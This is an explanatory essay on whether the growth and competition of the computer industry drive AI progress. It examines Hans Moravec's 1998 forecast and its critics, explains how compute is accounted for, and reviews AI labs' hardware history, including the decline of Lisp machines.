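# Does a large and competitive computer industry speed up AI? How hardware growth becomes AI capability

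## What does it mean for the computer industry to drive AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software, and what it can do depends in part on the computers it runs on. For most of the field's history, AI ran on computers that companies had designed for other customers, such as weapons laboratories, banks, offices and people playing video games. The price of a given amount of computing speed fell decade after decade, and many forecasts about AI assume that this decline drives progress in AI too.

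In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that AI would advance much faster in its second fifty years than in its first. One reason he gave was the "stupendous growth and competitiveness of the computer industry".

Spelled out, the claim is a chain with four links:

1. Scale and rivalry in the computer industry make computing cheaper.
2. The cheaper computing is of a kind that AI programs can use.
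3. AI projects get hold of it.
4. With more computing, AI systems become more capable.

Any of these can fail while the other three hold, as the price of computing shows. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, found that AI chip performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. Spending on those chips grew roughly sevenfold over the same period, so a booming industry does not guarantee falling prices in any given year.

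Machines can also be fast in a way that AI programs cannot exploit. Moravec spent a sabbatical in 1992 at Thinking Machines, the maker of the CM-2, a computer with thousands of tiny processors in a grid. He recalled in a 1998 exchange with critics that he tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot-mapping program onto one with 4,096 processors. Delays in passing data around held the program to about 40 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Two ordinary workstations like the one on his desk, which ran at 20 MIPS, would have been cheaper and far less trouble.

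AI projects can also fail to benefit from growth in computing power. According to Moravec's figures, general computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. The gap is smaller today, but according to Epoch AI, a lot of the world's AI computing power is still used by others than the leading AI companies.

The sharpest objection at the time was to the claim that more computing power leads to more capable AI. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that many AI researchers had deliberately chosen problems that they thought depended on how much a program knew. If they were right, faster computers would help them little. Moravec thought these researchers had made "a giant mistake", and that computer power determined how fast AI advanced. But he granted that if a few researchers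 suddenly received an enormous amount of it, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore".

### The units

Compute is the amount of calculation used to build or run an AI system. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. Multiplying 2.5 by 4.1 and then adding 0.3 takes two FLOP. The EU AI Act defines the unit in *Article 3*.

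FLOP/s is the number of FLOP performed per second. It is easy to confuse with FLOP, but it measures speed rather than a total, as kilometres per hour does rather than kilometres. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in a common 16-bit number format, according to the specifications in the University of Tübingen's *H100*. At that speed it would perform nearly 10^20 FLOP in a day.

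Moravec wrote before AI researchers commonly used FLOP, and he measured speed in MIPS, or millions of general instructions per second. He estimated that a computer needed 1 MIPS to track a white line on a mottled background and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Anders Sandberg, another of the 1998 commentators, objected that MIPS figures depend heavily on the test program and the machine's design. Moravec replied that the test suites he used usually agreed to within a factor of two. MIPS can't be converted exactly to FLOP/s, so comparisons between his machines and current chips are rough.

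Price-performance is how much computing speed one dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) calculates it from a chip's purchase price and theoretical top speed, leaving out electricity, cooling and buildings. Price-performance can rise in two ways. One is for engineers to design a better chip. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 cost at its launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times better per dollar. The other is a lower price for the same chip, which a rival can bring about by forcing the seller to accept a thinner profit. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so after inflation a dollar spent on H100s bought about a quarter more computing speed in 2025 than in 2023.

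Moore's law is the observation, named after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip doubled about every two years. It does not describe price or speed. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Twenty-five doublings over fifty years would bring that to 77 billion, and the H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion. Part of the increase comes from the H100 being a much larger piece of silicon.

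A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip originally designed for computer graphics. Drawing one frame of a video game takes much the same arithmetic for millions of dots on the screen, and a GPU does many of those calculations at once, while an ordinary processor (a CPU) does few. The large models behind current AI need the same sort of bulk arithmetic. "AI chip" is a wider term for any chip used mainly for AI. It includes Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and custom designs such as Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU. Google built the TPU for the large matrix operations in AI, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. To add up different kinds of chips, Epoch AI converts them all into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 GPU in its database *AI Chip Sales*. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per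 second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Training is building a model by adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, on large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a rule of thumb for the simplest kind of language model: inference takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and training takes about six. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A 500-token answer from that model takes about 10^13 FLOP, or a hundredth of a second on an H100 at top speed. The developer trains the model only once, but doing so takes as much compute as sixty billion such answers.

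### From dollars to compute

How much compute a project gets follows from four quantities:

> compute of a project = dollars spent on hardware × operations per second per dollar × running time × fraction of peak speed achieved

The dollars and seconds cancel, leaving a number of operations. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues use a similar formula to estimate how much compute went into published models. They multiply training time by the number of processor cores, the peak speed of each core, and the fraction of that speed the run achieved. The dollar version replaces the number of processors with a budget and a price because the argument about the computer industry depends on price.

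The last factor, utilisation, is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30–50% for large training runs. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Multiplying the chip-days by the 86,400 seconds in a day, the V100's peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives a total of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

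In a made-up example with rounder numbers, a company spends $10 million on chips that cost $25,000 each and run at 10^15 FLOP/s, close to the price and speed of an H100. It gets 400 chips, or 4 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, and runs them for 10 million seconds, a little under four months, at 40% of their peak speed. The first row below shows this project, and each of the other rows shows it with one quantity doubled.

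| Case | Hardware budget | FLOP/s per dollar | Running time (seconds) | Fraction of peak | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 million | 4 × 10^10 | 10 million | 0.4 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Better chips | $10 million | 8 × 10^10 | 10 million | 0.4 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Bigger budget | $20 million | 4 × 10^10 | 10 million | 0.4 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Longer run | $10 million | 4 × 10^10 | 20 million | 0.4 | 3.2 × 10^24 |

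All three changes double the compute, and you can't tell from the finished model which one happened, but they differ economically. Better hardware gives every buyer the same gain for the same money, and buyers can build on it the next year. Higher spending benefits only the buyer who spends, and repeating the gain means finding another $10 million and then another $20 million. A longer run is also a form of spending, because chips that are busy with one job for eight months can't be used for anything else. The purchase price overstates what a single run costs, though. If the chips last four years, four months of their time costs about $800,000. Higher utilisation differs from both better hardware and higher spending because it comes mostly from better software and networks and can never exceed 100%.

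The compute used to train leading AI models can grow simply because investors are willing to spend more, so its growth alone is not evidence that the computer industry is driving AI. In recent years, higher spending has accounted for much of the growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models is growing about fivefold a year, while the cost of training is growing 3.5-fold and the performance of AI chips per dollar only 1.49-fold.

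The formula is only an accounting, though, so it can't establish causes. Cheaper hardware may lead people to spend more, as Moravec expected. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the human brain, but he saw no sense in tying up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He expected large investments once the price had dropped far enough. If he was right, some of the growth the formula attributes to spending is an effect of better hardware, and a fair test of the claim has to allow for that.

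The formula also does not predict capability. Price-performance corresponds to the first link of the chain, utilisation to part of the second, and budget and running time to the third. Experiments are needed to find out what a model can do with 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP that it could not do with half as many.

### Hardware for everyone and hardware for AI

Moravec had the whole computer industry in mind. Its customers wanted spreadsheets, weather forecasts and faster workstations, and their money paid for the research and the factories. AI researchers benefited incidentally. This is general hardware growth. Growth in hardware for AI is separate because AI companies, and the cloud companies that rent computers to them, pay for it.

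The trade-off between general and specialised machines was already familiar in 1998. Moravec estimated that a general-purpose computer may need ten or more times the resources of a machine designed for one task. But its owner can reprogram it when the task changes. His example of specialisation was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess but only about a thousand at anything else. Dan Clemmensen, a computer engineer who took part in the 1998 discussion, agreed that special hardware had usually been more trouble than it was worth, since ordinary computers tended to catch up before anyone had finished the tools for using it, but he doubted that this would hold in every case. Moravec accepted that there were exceptions, but thought "the advantage may be fleeting", and cited modems, whose work ordinary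 processors were taking over.

The advantage has lasted for AI. Nvidia's data-centre division, which sells its AI chips but not its gaming ones, has brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for counting chip sales. The count excludes gaming GPUs, even though some AI practitioners use them. Epoch AI's headline figure, that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, therefore measures AI hardware specifically. It reflects AI companies' demand for chips at least as much as the computer industry's skill at making them, and it is not a measure of the general growth that Moravec described.

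The boundary is blurry further down the supply chain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes chips for Nvidia as well as for Apple and Qualcomm, according to the USCC glossary. When money from phones helps pay for a better way of printing transistors, AI chips can use it too.

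## Why did Hans Moravec expect AI to speed up?

Moravec, an AI researcher, observed in his essay that AI programs tended to improve at the pace at which researchers got faster computers. If that continued, one could predict when machines would match people from the computing power a human-level machine requires and the speed at which that power was getting cheaper. He estimated the first from the human eye and the second from the computer industry's record.

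Moravec also had to explain why AI had progressed so slowly. By his own estimate, computers had barely reached the mental level of insects after half a century of work, and many experienced AI researchers thought human-level machines were centuries away. He gave two reasons to expect faster progress. First, AI programs had run on about 1 MIPS of computing power from 1960 to 1990, but this then rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Second, the computer industry had become so large and competitive that it was improving computers faster than ever.

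### What competition had done to computers

Between 1940 and 1980, the computation that a given sum of money could buy rose a millionfold, or one doubling every two years. According to Moravec, the industry came to take that pace for granted. Companies that wanted to grow tried to beat it, and those that couldn't keep up lost business.

In the 1980s microcomputers reached ordinary consumers, and the industry became more diverse and competitive. Engineers replaced their drafting boards with cheap workstations and automated more of the design work. Bringing a new generation of computer to market took a company two years at the start of the decade and less than nine months by the end of the period Moravec described. The doubling time for computing power also shrank, to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. Over ten years, a 24-month doubling time multiplies computing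 power by 32, an 18-month one by about 100, and a 12-month one by about 1,000.

Moravec also plotted the computing power per dollar of 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. The points for the 1990s lie closer together than the earlier ones, probably, he thought, because competition drove underperforming machines off the market sooner.

This evidence that competition sped up computers is weaker than it seems. When weak machines leave the market, average value for money rises without the best machine improving. Computer performance had also been doubling every two years for decades before the crowded consumer market existed, so competition in that market can explain at most the drop in doubling time from 24 months to 12. Moravec also says that engineers had begun using computers to design computers, which could explain the same drop.

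In 1996 newspapers and scientific magazines were warning that progress in electronics might have only a decade left, partly because a new chip factory would soon cost a billion dollars. Moravec took that cost as a good sign. He pointed out that cheaper factories could make the same chips, but in smaller quantities and at a higher cost per chip. Firms built giant plants, he argued, because they were competing for customers in "a battle of titans driving down costs to the users". He was right that an expensive factory is not a physical limit. But the billion-dollar cost also keeps new firms out, and Moravec did not discuss what would happen to prices if most of the existing firms were driven out of the market.

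Moravec had a precedent for expecting the industry to overcome physical limits. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers wrote articles explaining why progress would soon end. They said that chips would overheat, stray atoms would ruin the tiny components, and the details would soon be smaller than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Instead, progress sped up. Research laboratories had had solutions for years, and firms paid to turn them into production methods once they needed them. "Where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way," Moravec wrote. He expected existing techniques to last about another decade, after which components that exploit quantum effects would start to take over. His argument relies on a big, competitive industry mainly to pay for ways around such obstacles.

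### From the retina to the brain

To work out how much computing power human-level AI would need, Moravec began with thirty years of robot vision. He had a rough idea of what a program could see at each speed:

| Speed (MIPS) | What a vision program can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background |
| 10 | Follow complex patches of grey, as cruise missiles did |
| 100 | Follow less predictable features, such as roads |
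| 1,000 | Get a coarse sense of three-dimensional space |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last row is partly a projection. Programs could already find objects in clutter, but they took about an hour at 10 MIPS. A machine a thousand times faster would need around four seconds.

Human abilities lie far beyond the end of this table, so he looked for a piece of the nervous system that did a job programmers already understood. He chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement before sending signals to the brain. The calculation has four steps:

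1. The retina makes about a million detections of edges or motion in each image, and processes about ten images per second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS.

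Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second works out to about 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed instead that efficient programs could reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together, without copying each cell.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, and an ordinary computer used about 16,000 instructions on each position, so he rated the machine at 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because he had no independent measurement of that fraction.

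Sandberg criticized how Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain. The retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion to a trillion, so by neuron count the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger, which would lower the requirement to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. (Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but by this arithmetic it would be too large.) He got 10 billion MIPS when he instead counted signals between clusters of cells in the cortex. Moravec defended volume as the better guide, arguing that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size. He admitted that the retina was atypical and that he would have used another part of the brain if he had known a convincing computer equivalent for it.

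The estimate also covers only the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one. Moravec imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, that would work through large training sets and copy the results into every robot sold. But he did not include these machines in his forecast.

### Turning the estimate into a date

Moravec (1998) wrote in *Power and Presence*, a summary of a chapter from his book, that a personal computer had passed 100 MIPS by 1997. A hundred million MIPS is a million times more, or about twenty doublings. If computer speed kept doubling every 12 months, personal computers would get there in about 2017; at 18 months it would be 2027, and at 24 months 2037. Moravec himself expected a machine costing about $1,000 to get there in the 2020s.

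The date depends much more on the industry's pace than on Moravec's retina-based estimate of the brain's computing. If the brain needs ten times as much computing as he thought, the date moves by a little over three years at the 12-month pace. If the doubling time slips from 12 months back to 24, the date moves by twenty years. Even the full range between Sandberg's lowest and highest figures, a factor of 10,000, would move it by only about thirteen years at the fast pace. The claim that AI would speed up depends on computers getting cheaper, researchers getting them, and programs improving as a result, not on the brain estimate.

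The philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned similarly in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He used Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as a lower bound for the human brain. His upper bound of roughly 10^17 assumed simulating every neuron separately, with 10^11 neurons, 5,000 connections per neuron, and 100 signals per second on each connection, at about 5 bits per signal. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for such machines.

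Bostrom also relied on rivalry among chipmakers, who used Moore's law to decide which chip they had to develop to stay competitive. But he trusted the trend for only about fifteen more years, and warned that it could slow when spending on chip research levelled off. He treated software as a separate problem. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would need another fifteen years to learn enough about the brain for programmers to imitate its basic principles.

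IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed the lower bound in 2005, on schedule. In a postscript that October, Bostrom reported that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. This is evidence against the view that AI would appear as soon as the hardware did, but it counts less against Moravec, who had said that nobody would use a supercomputer to imitate a person and that AI had to wait for cheap machines.

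### Objections that speed was not the limit

The disputes about neurons concern only Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. More serious objections concern the last step of his argument, from more computing to better AI. If these objections are right, AI will not speed up much even if the industry makes computers as cheap as Moravec hoped.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had made this objection two decades earlier, when Moravec argued in another essay that AI needed about a million times more processing power. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more power. He thought existing computers could achieve it if people programmed them well enough. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's million-fold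 increase.

Hanson's version concerned Moravec's choice of evidence. Chess, image analysis, speech recognition and handwriting recognition had all improved along with hardware. But many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed limited by computer speed, so progress in them is weak evidence about the knowledge-limited problems those researchers preferred. CYC, a giant collection of facts and rules of thumb, was one such knowledge-limited project. A team had been entering its contents by hand for over a decade, and faster computers would not have sped up that work.

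Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous speed and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would help anyone acquire those terabytes. Moravec never fully answered, but he agreed that bigger systems would need far more data gathering and hoped that a commercial robot industry would do it.

Moravec gave a better reply in his own essay, with examples of extra speed letting programs learn what people would otherwise have had to write down for them. When common computers ran at 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition had changed in the same way. Sphinx II, a 1992 system from Carnegie Mellon University, learned to detect words from hundreds of hours of recordings by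 thousands of volunteers.

Later language models do this on a much larger scale. The essayist Gwern (2020) describes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* how OpenAI's GPT-3 learned translation, arithmetic and verbal analogies just by predicting the next word in a large collection of internet text. Many of these were the kind of task that Hanson's colleagues had considered limited by knowledge, so his division between the two kinds of field has not lasted. He was still right that the knowledge had to come from somewhere. It came from text people had put on the internet rather than from Moravec's robots.

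MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* goes further and argues that algorithms and data are "downstream of compute". Many essential ideas existed long before anyone could test them properly, including the psychologist Jeffrey Elman's proposal to predict text with a neural network. With more computing power and data, earlier researchers might have found the missing ideas sooner, because impressive results would have shown them which directions were worth pursuing. This is plausible, but nobody can test it directly.

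Personal experience also supports this view. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) recalls spending months at Oxford on carefully designed vision systems, which a simple system with far more training compute then beat in early 2021. But Hanson had already classed computer vision as one of the fields limited by speed, so the episode does little to answer him.

Wlodzislaw Duch, a computational intelligence researcher at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Poland, cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as a counterexample. This government programme of the 1980s had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but "not much came out of it". Duch thought an intelligent machine needed the right structure as well as speed. He wrote that chess was relatively simple in this respect, while the board game Go was much harder and everyday thinking harder still.

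Moravec replied that AI researchers underestimated scale, but he did not address the Japanese project. Nobody expects a mouse to think like a person, though a human brain is only about a thousand times the size of a mouse's. The computers AI had used fell short of the human brain by a factor of about a hundred million. He also pointed to the mobile robots around him, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s and were now driving across country.

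Duch's example counts against the idea that any fast computer is enough. The Fifth Generation machines were fast at logical inference, but speed at one method helps little if the method is wrong. Progress in Go supported both Duch and Moravec. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength, and according to Gwern it did so by training a bigger model on a richer signal. It needed a structure that could learn, as Duch would have expected, and a great deal of computing power.

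### Can a hardware forecast date AI?

The best-known later criticism of Moravec is of his date for human-level AI, not his argument about the industry. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, wrote a dialogue with an imaginary Moravec of 1988, the year Moravec's book *Mind Children* was published. The character predicts that supercomputers will match the brain by performing 10^13 operations per second by about 2010, and that human-level AI will therefore arrive around then. The hardware prediction was very good, since supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive as predicted.

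Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that the timing depends on three things: computing power, progress in understanding minds and algorithms, and how much computing power a given level of understanding would require. Only the first can be plotted on a graph. The second is much harder to measure, and almost nobody knows the third. Ignorance of either is enough to ruin the forecast. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, you couldn't use it to date the disaster without knowing the current minimum.

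This seems right about the dates, but several readers objected in the comments that it was unfair to Moravec. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called the portrait uncharitable. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, skimmed *Mind Children* and reported that Moravec predicted a personal computer with the power of a human brain in 40 years, which means 2028. Moravec also seemed to expect machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, and Kokotajlo found no earlier date. Gwern pointed out that the 1998 essay gives a date only for the hardware. It treats cheap computing as a prerequisite for research to properly begin, and Moravec did not commit to how long that research would take. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have updated a wrong argument after ten more years. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power did rise in that decade, from 10^13 operations per second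 to 10^14.

Gwern's fuller defence is that AI progress depends on the hardware individual researchers can afford. Historians of the field usually date the deep learning boom to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program that a graduate student trained on two video-game graphics cards with a list price of $500 each. If progress depended on the size of the largest supercomputer, the boom could have started years earlier in a national laboratory. It started when an individual researcher could afford the hardware, as Moravec had predicted, and it used chips that a mass consumer market had paid for.

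Gwern (2026), an admirer of Moravec, treats his forecast as vindicated but questions whether he was right for the right reasons. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list Gwern drew up with the help of AI models for another journalist's interview, asks whether Moravec would still extrapolate from the retina, which part of the forecast was only accidentally right, and whether the computing power used in training, which he left out, would have been the better measure.

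David Villa, another of the 1998 commentators, asked why anyone should wait for the computer industry. If twenty million dollars would buy a machine close to human level, then thirty or forty million might buy one beyond it, and that machine could help build cheaper successors. Moravec thought the real cost would be at least hundreds of millions, and that too few people believed in AI to pay it. He also wrote that computing power was growing exponentially with time, while money could buy "merely linear increases". He preferred to keep working patiently towards AI "around 2020". His point about exponential growth is the strongest claim he made for the industry, but it holds only while budgets stay roughly level. Since then, the cost of training leading language models has grown exponentially, and faster than the performance a dollar buys.

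## Why did AI gain so little from faster computers before 1990?

In AI's early decades, the amount that laboratories spent on each computer fell. According to Moravec, this cancelled out nearly everything AI could have gained from the computer industry between 1960 and 1990.

### What AI laboratories could afford

In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers, often the IBM 704, which cost $2 million at the time. By 1960 the first reasoning and translation programs had disappointed their sponsors. But the Soviet Union had surprised the United States in 1957 by launching Sputnik, the first satellite, and the US government kept funding AI in case the next surprise came from that field. The funding was moderate, and the centres used it to buy mid-sized machines such as the PDP-6 from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC).

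Military support dropped sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and AI laboratories used PDP-10s for almost all of the 1970s. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but by then more research groups were competing for it. Many of these groups bought DEC's VAX. By the mid-1980s, individual researchers had their own workstations, typically a Sun-3.

| Machine | Year | Price (1997 dollars) | Speed (MIPS) | MIPS per million dollars |
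|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 1955 | $10.3 million | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| PDP-6 | 1964 | $1.4 million | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| PDP-10 | 1968 | $2.2 million | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| VAX 11/780 | 1977 | $464,000 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Sun-3 | 1986 | $14,100 | 2.1 | 145 |

These figures come from the appendix to Moravec's essay. In the main text he rates the IBM 704 as faster, at "a good fraction of a MIPS", and gives the price of a VAX as $100,000.

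From the IBM 704 to the Sun-3, speed per dollar rose about 28,000-fold. AI laboratories used most of this gain to spend less on each machine. The price of their machines fell about 730-fold, while the speed rose only 38-fold. Moravec's statement that AI barely budged from 1 MIPS is too strong for the 1960s but close to the truth afterwards. In the 18 years between the PDP-10 and the Sun-3, speed rose only threefold, although speed per dollar rose almost 500-fold.

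Faster machines existed. The Cray-2, a 1985 supercomputer, ran at 824 MIPS and cost $14.5 million in 1997 dollars, not much more than an IBM 704 had cost. A laboratory that still spent as much on a single machine as it had in the 1950s could nearly have bought one 400 times as fast as a Sun-3.

The hundred-thousandfold growth that AI gained little from was mainly a fall in the price of computing. In the appendix, value for money rises about 150,000-fold from the IBM 7090 of 1959 to the best-value personal computer of 1990. The speed of the largest machines rose only about 2,500-fold from the IBM 7090 to the Cray-2. Most of the industry's progress went into making computers available to more people, including AI researchers.

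Around 1980, fifteen researchers at the AI laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shared one computer with a 1 MHz processor, as the engineer Dan Weinreb recalls in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*. A Sun-3 had one user. If fifteen people running programs on one PDP-10 each got a Sun-3, the speed available to each person rose almost fiftyfold, but it only tripled for a program that had already had the whole PDP-10 to itself. Researchers gained shorter waits and more convenience, but they could not run much more demanding programs.

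### Was it poverty or choice?

Hanson asked whether AI's progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one that any researcher had. If it was the typical computer, sponsors could have sped up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered that taking the equipment from 99% of AI sites and giving it to the other 1% would have multiplied each remaining site's computing power by 100. He estimated that this would have put those sites about seven years ahead, but thought the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that by Moravec's own logic the plan would still have sped up AI, since giving 10% of the money to 1% of the researchers leaves each with ten times as much.

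Moravec got seven years by assuming that computers double in power every year, as they did in the late 1990s. In the 1960s and 1970s, when doubling took two years, a hundredfold advantage in computing power was a lead of about thirteen years. Concentrating the hardware would have made a large difference to any project that needed speed.

Moravec's main explanation is that AI never had enough money for a supercomputer. A lesser one is that McCarthy and others thought such power unnecessary and taught their students the same. Lack of money explains the 1970s better than the 1980s. In 1986 customers bought about $200 million worth of computers designed for Lisp, the programming language AI researchers preferred, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis on 1980s AI companies. The same money would have paid for twenty Cray-2s. Many of the buyers were companies with no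 reason to pool their budgets, so nobody could simply have redirected the money to supercomputers. But the field as a whole was no longer poor, and it spent its money on many small machines.

### Did the largest projects stand still too?

Later estimates of how much compute early AI systems used seem to contradict Moravec. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", originally covered prominent results from 2012 onwards. OpenAI later extended it back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law.

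Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, got a similar result from 19 systems from 1952 to 2010. Training compute doubled every 21.3 months (95% confidence interval 17 to 29 months). Among the ten systems that set a new compute record, it doubled every 19.9 months. Over thirty years, doubling every 21.3 months multiplies compute by about 120,000, which is roughly the growth AI is supposed to have missed.

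The two accounts can both be right, because Moravec measured speed and the later studies measured the total number of operations in a training run, which also depends on how long the run lasts. The trend line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted starts at 3 × 10^4 FLOP in 1952. At their doubling time, it reaches about 7 × 10^5 FLOP in 1960 and 8 × 10^10 in 1990. If one instruction counts as one operation, a 1-MIPS computer would finish the 1960 run in under a second and the 1990 run in about a day. If each operation takes ten instructions, the 1990 run would still take only about ten days. Because the earliest runs took almost no time, training runs could have followed the trend for thirty years without faster computers.

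This is only a calculation from a fitted line, and some of the researchers behind these systems surely had faster machines. But Moravec did run learning programs for weeks over holiday periods, on a few dozen workstations at once, and wrote that many others had done so too. He could not routinely control a robot this way, because the workstations' usual users complained when their machines slowed down. Moravec, a roboticist, had good reason to care about MIPS, because a robot has to react immediately and a slow computer can't compensate by running for longer.

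The studies also looked at different projects. Moravec described the computers that typical AI programs ran on, while Sevilla and colleagues selected milestones. To be included, a system had to learn, advance the state of the art and be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. These criteria exclude programs with hand-written rules, which were a large part of AI at the time and used no training compute. The sample has 19 systems over 58 years, or about one every three years, which is too few to show what an ordinary laboratory was doing.

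OpenAI also noted that AI's booms and busts hardly show up in its data. This is weak evidence that funding did not matter, because OpenAI aimed only to get its older estimates right to within a factor of ten, and Sevilla and colleagues report that those estimates come from ten papers. If compute doubles every two years, a complete halt for ten years would put AI only 32-fold behind the trend, and tenfold errors in so few estimates could hide much of that gap.

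Moravec's standstill fairly describes the speed of ordinary AI programs, but not the compute used by the most notable learning systems. That compute grew about as fast as computing got cheaper, so their developers didn't need to keep spending more. Since 2010, by contrast, training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year, mostly because of higher spending, according to Epoch AI.

### Why computers built for AI lost

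AI researchers also tried to get more power by designing their own computers, the best known of which was the Lisp machine. Lisp stores both data and programs as lists that can grow while a program runs, which takes a lot of memory. A PDP-10 could address only about 262,000 memory locations, too few for the large programs researchers had in mind. It was also too slow to give several people responsive programming tools at once.

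In 1974 Tom Knight and colleagues at MIT's AI laboratory set out to build a better computer. In his 1979 thesis, Knight compared how the PDP-10 and his own machine, the CADR, stored a short program for computing factorials. The program took 16 instructions and 576 bits on the PDP-10, and 10 instructions and 160 bits on the CADR (Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, *Symbolics, Inc*).

Researchers from the laboratory founded Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. in 1980 to sell such machines. The specialised design was an advantage at first. The Computer History Museum's *LMI Lambda* describes one of these computers as faster and cheaper for Lisp than a conventional machine. But Symbolics' product sales fell from $101.6 million in 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988, according to Graylin and colleagues. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993.

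Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, blames two developments in particular. Programmers found ways to run Lisp well enough on ordinary processors, and rival workstation makers could buy ever faster and cheaper processors from Intel, Motorola and IBM. These chipmakers could spread the cost of a new design over a huge market. Symbolics designed its own processors and built only 1,000 to 2,000 of its main model, the 3600, according to Phillips. In the mid-1980s its computers were still much better for Lisp than a Sun workstation, but cost about twice as much. By 1999 a general-purpose DEC Alpha computer could imitate a Symbolics machine in software about as fast as Symbolics' fastest chips.

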